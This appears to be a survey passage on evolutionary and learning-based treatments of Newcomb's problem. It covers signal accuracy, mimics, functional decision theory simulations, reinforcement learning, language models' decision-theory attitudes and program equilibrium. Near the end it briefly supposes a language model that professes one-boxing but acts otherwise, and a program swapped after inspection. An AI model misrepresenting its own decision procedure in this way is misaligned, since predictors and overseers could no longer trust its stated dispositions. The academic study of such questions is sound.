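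Either of Spohn's graphs could describe the 2001 model, depending on where the signal comes from. If a gene produces both the signal and the rule of calculation, replacing a backtracker's rule without changing the gene would leave the box full, and she would earn $1,001,000. If the rule itself produces the signal, the same change would empty the box, and she would earn $1,000. Selection works the same way in both cases, because children inherit the gene and the rule together. But the distinction matters to a person deciding how to reason, since her earnings after changing her rule would differ by a million dollars between the two cases.

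Spohn and his allies disagree with Albert and Heiner about what distinguishes one-boxers from two-boxers. Albert and Heiner use two decision rules and describe the causes as an outside theorist would see them, whereas Spohn allows only one rational rule and describes the causes from the chooser's point of view. On his account, one-boxers are those who decide early, and because people can choose when to decide, they can in effect choose their type. He also hopes to do without signals, since a predictor who understands rationality could work out what a rational person has decided.

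Most people who face the boxes have never thought about the problem, so it is unclear how they could have decided before the prediction. Spohn answers that people often find, on reflection, that they were already committed, much as they believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that Spohn's answer conflicts with the ordinary idea that people can reconsider a view and change it. The objection has less force against Albert and Heiner, whose predictees can reconsider as often as they like but always with the same inherited rule. That raises a different worry, which Neal attributes to the philosopher J. L. Mackie, that asking what a person should do is pointless if earlier character settles the choice.

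Neal thinks causal decision theory gives the right answer in every version of the puzzle, but that the answer varies with how the predictor works. A realistic predictor could examine people, look up their histories and exploit statistical patterns. He would be far from perfect, but accurate enough for evidential theory to recommend taking one box. Neal argues that it would be rational to take both. Albert and Heiner's predictors are close to this kind when they sometimes misread a signal.

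He argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the chooser's thoughts. If a mind is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious and could not tell itself from the real person. The chooser would then have to allow that she might be the simulation, and if she is, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose she gives this a probability of one half and cares about what the real person receives. One-boxing gains 1,000 if she is the simulation and loses 1 if she is not, an average gain of 499.5. The average is positive whenever the probability that she is the simulation is above 1 in 1,001, so causal decision theory recommends taking one box.

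## Later work: unreliable signals, deception and artificial agents

Faces and tones of voice are weak evidence of how people make decisions, so real predictors would often misread the people they meet. Let q be the signal accuracy, the probability that a predictor reads a predictee's type correctly, and assume it is the same for both types. If predictors fill the box when they see a one-boxer's signal and leave it empty otherwise, the average payoffs are the same as those Gardner's readers calculated for a single chooser facing a predictor with accuracy q. One-boxers therefore earn more on average than two-boxers when q exceeds 0.5005. A backtracker who knows q takes one box when q is above this threshold and both when it is below, so she always chooses as the more successful type does.

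### Predictors who know how common each type is

A predictor who wants to be right should consider both the signal and how common one-boxers are. If one-boxers are very rare, most people who look like one-boxers are two-boxers he has misread, just as most positive tests for a rare disease are false alarms. Suppose, for example, that each type always makes the same choice, and that predictors know the share x of one-boxers and value correct predictions of either choice equally.

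Among all encounters, a fraction qx involve one-boxers who look like one-boxers, and a fraction (1 − q)(1 − x) involve two-boxers who look like one-boxers. A predictor who sees a one-boxer's signal fills the box if qx > (1 − q)(1 − x), which simplifies to x > 1 − q. By the same reasoning, he fills the box for someone with a two-boxer's signal only if (1 − q)x > q(1 − x), or x > q. With q = 0.9, his behaviour changes at 10 per cent and at 90 per cent:

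| Share of one-boxers | Predictors' behaviour | One-boxers earn | Two-boxers earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Leave every box empty | 0 | 1 |
| 10% to 90% | Follow the signal | 900 | 101 |
| Above 90% | Fill every box | 1,000 | 1,001 |

One-boxers die out if they start below 10 per cent of the population. If they start above 10 per cent and selection is gradual, their share settles at 90 per cent, and two-boxers survive as a small minority. At that share, a predictor who sees a two-boxer's signal is equally likely to be right whether or not he fills the box. Both types earn $999,875 when predictors who see that signal fill the box 99.875 per cent of the time.

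The outcome now depends on the starting point, unlike when predictors never misread a type. It also depends on the predictors' values. If they scored nine points for correctly predicting one-boxing and one point for correctly predicting two-boxing, one-boxers could spread from a share of 1.2 per cent, but they would settle at 50 per cent because predictors would start filling every box much sooner.

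Below the 10 per cent line, a true backtracker would do slightly better than a habitual one-boxer. She would realise that predictors were leaving every box empty regardless of her signal, so she would take both boxes and earn 1, the same as a disconnector. Backtrackers could survive there as a small group, though selection would not increase their numbers.

### Signals that come in degrees

The 10 per cent barrier depends on the signal having only two values. Real signals vary in strength, and a cautious observer can wait for a strong one. Signal-detection theory describes his options with an ROC curve, which plots his rate of correct detections against his rate of false alarms at each possible cut-off.

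Heiner (2002), in *Robust Evolution Of Contingent Cooperation In Pure One-Shot Prisoners' Dilemmas. Part I*, applied these curves to strangers who meet once, know nothing of each other's past and have no preference for fairness or altruism. Players who use a signal to decide whom to play with, or when to leave, cannot survive among a large majority of defectors if finding another partner lowers their payoff at all, even if they recognise their own type perfectly. Players who accept any partner but use the signal to decide whether to cooperate spread from any starting population until everyone is a contingent cooperator, provided they can detect their own type better than chance.

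This result requires the "fear" payoff difference to be less than the "greed" and "cooperation" differences combined. Fear is usually the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too, greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and the cooperation difference is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. In the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's sums of money, fear and greed are 1 each and the cooperation difference is 999, so the condition holds easily. *Robust Evolution Of Contingent Cooperation In Pure One-Shot Prisoners' Dilemmas. Part II* (2002) derives predictions about how cooperation varies with these differences and with face-to-face discussion. Heiner says these predictions agree with a large body of experiments.

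A similar calculation, again only an illustration, shows how much graded signals help one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the strength of each person's signal follows a bell curve, with a higher average for one-boxers, and a cut-off halfway between the two curves classifies 90 per cent of each type correctly. When one-boxers are 1 per cent of the population, the predictor who is right most often uses a much stricter cut-off. He fills the box for about 30 per cent of one-boxers and 0.1 per cent of two-boxers. One-boxers then earn about 305 and two-boxers about 2, so one-boxers spread, whereas with the two-valued signal they would have died out at this share. With graded signals, they die out only if they are rarer than about one in 74,000, and two-boxers eventually fall to about that frequency.

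### Hidden types and mimics

If the signal carries no information, two-boxers win. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, a survey by Alger and Weibull (2018), describes a more general result of this kind from economics. Evolution favours *Homo oeconomicus*, a person who cares only about their own material payoff, when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. A mutant with other preferences then cannot change how others treat her and almost never meets another mutant, so she can only lose by departing from what maximises her own material payoff. The theorems do not directly cover Albert and Heiner's types, which differ in how they calculate rather than in what they want, but a backtracker whose type is hidden likewise gives up $1,000 and gets nothing in return.

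When players can see each other's preferences, material self-interest is unstable in almost all games. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, each player gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. Mutants who cooperate only with each other do as well against the self-interested residents as the residents themselves do, and better against each other.

Visibility can also favour aggression. Alger and Weibull describe a contest in which two aggressive players each lose 1, an aggressive player gets 4 against one who backs down, and two peaceful players get 2 each. A player visibly committed to aggression does well because self-interested opponents back down, and the population can settle at ten such players for every three self-interested ones. Visible commitments succeed when they change other people's behaviour to one's advantage, and one-boxing does this only because predictors respond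 to it by filling the box.

Visibility also allows mimics, who look like backtrackers but take both boxes. If predictors cannot tell the two apart, a mimic earns 1,001 and a backtracker 1,000, so mimics slowly spread among those who look like backtrackers. Once mimics became common, predictors would stop trusting the signal, and the real backtrackers would earn nothing and die out.

The mimic's advantage is tiny, though, and disappears if keeping up the appearance costs more than $1,000 a round. It also disappears if predictors see through more than one mimic in a thousand and never mistake a backtracker for a mimic. In the trust game of Güth, Kliemt and Peleg, trustworthiness spread only while more than half the players could detect types, so one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is much better protected against mimics than trustworthiness is in that game.

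That defence relies on an assumption about how well mimics and predictors perform, but evolution should explain their performance too. Heller and Mohlin (2015), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, quote a complaint by the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson: "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible". In Heller and Mohlin's model, each person inherits preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, with higher levels carrying larger fitness penalties. When two people of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one sees the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about her intentions. People of equal level see each other's preferences accurately.

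Heller and Mohlin found that, even when some people can deceive others, only efficient outcomes, those with the highest joint payoff, can be stable in almost all games. If the most sophisticated type plays inefficiently against itself, a mutant of the same level can outperform it by playing efficiently with fellow mutants and imitating it in every other encounter. The argument depends on people of equal level recognising each other. If they can't, inefficient outcomes can be stable too.

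Efficiency is necessary but not sufficient for stability in this model. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is efficient but each player gains by defecting, so the 2015 version has no stable state. In the published version, deceivers succeed only in some encounters, and an efficient outcome is stable if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. Newcomb's problem differs in having two unlike roles, but the comparison is the same as for the mimic above, between $1,000 and the cost of fooling a predictor.

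*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* raises a related doubt about the indirect-evolution method. Indirect-evolution models usually assume that agents always play an equilibrium given their own preferences, and the models' conclusions can change if agents may use other strategies.

### Evolving programs

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), Topper ran simulations much like the 2001 model, without citing it. The simulations pitted causal decision theory against functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure matters, including in a predictor's model of it. Functional theory recommends one-boxing, but unlike evidential theory it also recommends smoking when a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer.

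His first contest was a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each player 7 and mutual defection gave each 4, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 10 and the cooperator got 1. A population of 10,000 began with equal numbers of functional agents, unconditional cooperators and defectors. The defectors stood in for causal theorists. Each agent saw a signal of its partner's type that was right 90 per cent of the time, and functional agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another functional agent. In the first generation functional agents averaged 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. The functional agents eventually took over the population.

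Functional agents needed a signal accuracy of about 0.65 to do better than defectors. At 0.6 and below they always defected, so they did only as well as the defectors. When about nine in ten agents were defectors at the start, functional agents eventually won, but only because random mutation kept adding more of them. Without mutation, the ratio stayed near nine to one. Backtrackers who are too rare to gain from a two-valued signal are in the same position. Their flexibility lets them survive, but they need luck to become common enough to benefit from it.

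Topper then used the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The larger prize was 10,000, the smaller 1,000, and the predictor was right 99 per cent of the time about what an agent would do on seeing both boxes full. Functional agents left the 1,000 behind and averaged 9,910 a round, while causal agents averaged 1,100. Functional agents took over within 100 generations. They also dominated three of six further runs with random prizes and accuracies.

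These results are good evidence that the mechanism works with finite populations and noisy signals. They are weaker evidence for functional decision theory in particular, because Topper left out evidential theorists and assumed predictors who respond to the agent's policy. He also left out mimics, which are defectors with the same signal as his functional agents. In a population of only functional agents, each earns 6.7 in the prisoner's dilemma, while a mimic would earn 9.4.

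### Agents that learn

Learning, like evolution, makes successful behaviour more common, but it does so within one agent's life. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) left open which decision theory, if any, describes existing learning algorithms. A footnote lists preliminary work on the question, including "perhaps Albert and Heiner (2001)". The hedge is reasonable because the predictees in Albert and Heiner's model never learn a new rule.

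Oesterheld studied an artificial agent that tries to maximise a score given by an overseer. Suppose the agent faces a predictor that is 90 per cent accurate, and the overseer never sees the money but estimates it from the agent's choice. Using ordinary conditional probabilities, the overseer would score one-boxing at 900 and two-boxing at 101. Even an agent that follows causal decision theory would then take one box, because its choice causes the score. If the overseer instead counts the money, the agent's choice depends on its own decision theory.

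An earlier note, *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld 2018), considers an agent that repeats the actions that high rewards have followed in similar problems. If one-boxing has usually brought a million and two-boxing a thousand, the agent takes one box. Standard reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and reward, can lead to two-boxing, although it sounds like the same procedure.

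Bell, Linsefors and colleagues explain why in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). Each of their agents has a policy, which sets the probability of taking each action, and keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. The predictor responds to the policy but cannot foresee which action the agent will draw from it. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the probability that the opaque box holds 10 equals the probability that the agent takes only that box, and taking both boxes always adds 5.

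| Agent's probability of one-boxing | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Whatever the agent's current policy, two-boxing earns more than one-boxing, so an agent that compares the two actions moves towards two-boxing. Each step makes the predictor less generous, and the agent ends up with 5 when it could have had 10.

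Bell and colleagues proved a general theorem that if such an agent settles on a policy, with accurate estimates and less and less experimentation, the policy must be "ratifiable". This means that every action the policy uses must be the best available given that policy. Always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in this problem. An agent that stops trying two-boxing can remain a one-boxer, but only because it never finds out what the second box would add. In some other problems, the agent never settles on a policy.

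Bell and colleagues' agents behave differently from Albert and Heiner's because they use rewards to assign values to single actions rather than whole policies. Bell and colleagues place the 2001 paper among studies in which a learner assigns values to whole policies, as selection on inherited types also does. Their own agents are closer to the simpler evolutionary model, in which a mutation changes only the act and the predictor cannot detect it. If the predictor instead foresees each action with fixed accuracy, even when the agent experiments, the problem becomes an ordinary one for reinforcement learning, and the agent will learn to take one box if the predictor is accurate enough.

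In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that evaluates whole policies by their worst-case expected reward. With 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one, the agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55. The threshold formula for signal accuracy gives the same number, 1/2 + 1/20 = 0.55. They gave the agent the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so the experiment does not show that it could have learned to take one box.

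### Language models

In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported an informal test in which every language model tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, favoured taking only one box. A follow-up with models from early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1 Box Smoking Thirder*, found that they also recommended smoking in the gene example. That combination fits functional decision theory better than evidential or causal theory.

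These answers may reflect the text the models were trained on more than any reasoning. A commenter on the 2025 test pointed out that some models called the predictor "Omega", a name that is rare among philosophers but common on the forum LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular.

DTBench, described by the research group Epoch AI, tests models more systematically. It has 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these questions, 407 have objectively correct answers and 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. The distinction matters because a model can understand the arguments and still favour either side.

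*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on games like a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself changed the attitudes of the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. After training, 24 of its answers had moved from the evidential side to the causal side, and only 2 had moved the other way. Bell and colleagues' theorem suggests a possible reason. A copy shares the model's policy but draws its own action, so defecting earns more reward at any given policy. However, their proofs cover simpler learners, and the shift was modest. Two other 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each preferred functional decision theory in all 100 trials.

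None of these answers shows what a model would do with real stakes. A predictor who used them would be relying on a signal that training can change. A model that endorses one-boxing but takes both boxes would be a mimic in the sense above.

### Source code as a visible type

A program's code looks like a far better signal than a blush, because it determines how the program chooses, it exists before the choice, and a predictor can run a copy to see what it chooses. Topper argues that full access to an opponent's decision algorithm could make prediction perfect.

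Game theorists have studied programs that read each other's code before playing. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, starts from a program Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004 that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two such programs cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, but a trivial difference in their code would end the cooperation. Oesterheld's alternative sometimes cooperates unconditionally and otherwise does what its opponent would do against it. It responds to its opponent's behaviour, much as Albert and Heiner's predictors do.

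A predictor who can read an agent's code may still be unsure what the agent will choose. Bell and colleagues note that he may know the probability of each action without knowing which one the agent will take, and that he may have to estimate even those probabilities by running the program many times. Having the code and weights of a large neural network is far from enough to understand how it decides.

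The comparison with an inherited type also fails if the program can change. A predictee in the 2001 model keeps her type for life, but a program's owner can show the predictor one program and run another, or replace the program after the predictor fills the box. Code works as a visible type only if the predictor can verify that the program he examined is the one that will choose.

Selection also works differently for artificial agents. In the model, a type spreads because it earns more from predictors. Developers, however, decide which programs to copy, and they may care far more about cost, usefulness or safety than about these earnings. One-boxing programs would spread for the reason Albert and Heiner give only if developers kept the programs that did well with predictors and judged each program by its overall results, including how others treated it because of the kind of program it was.
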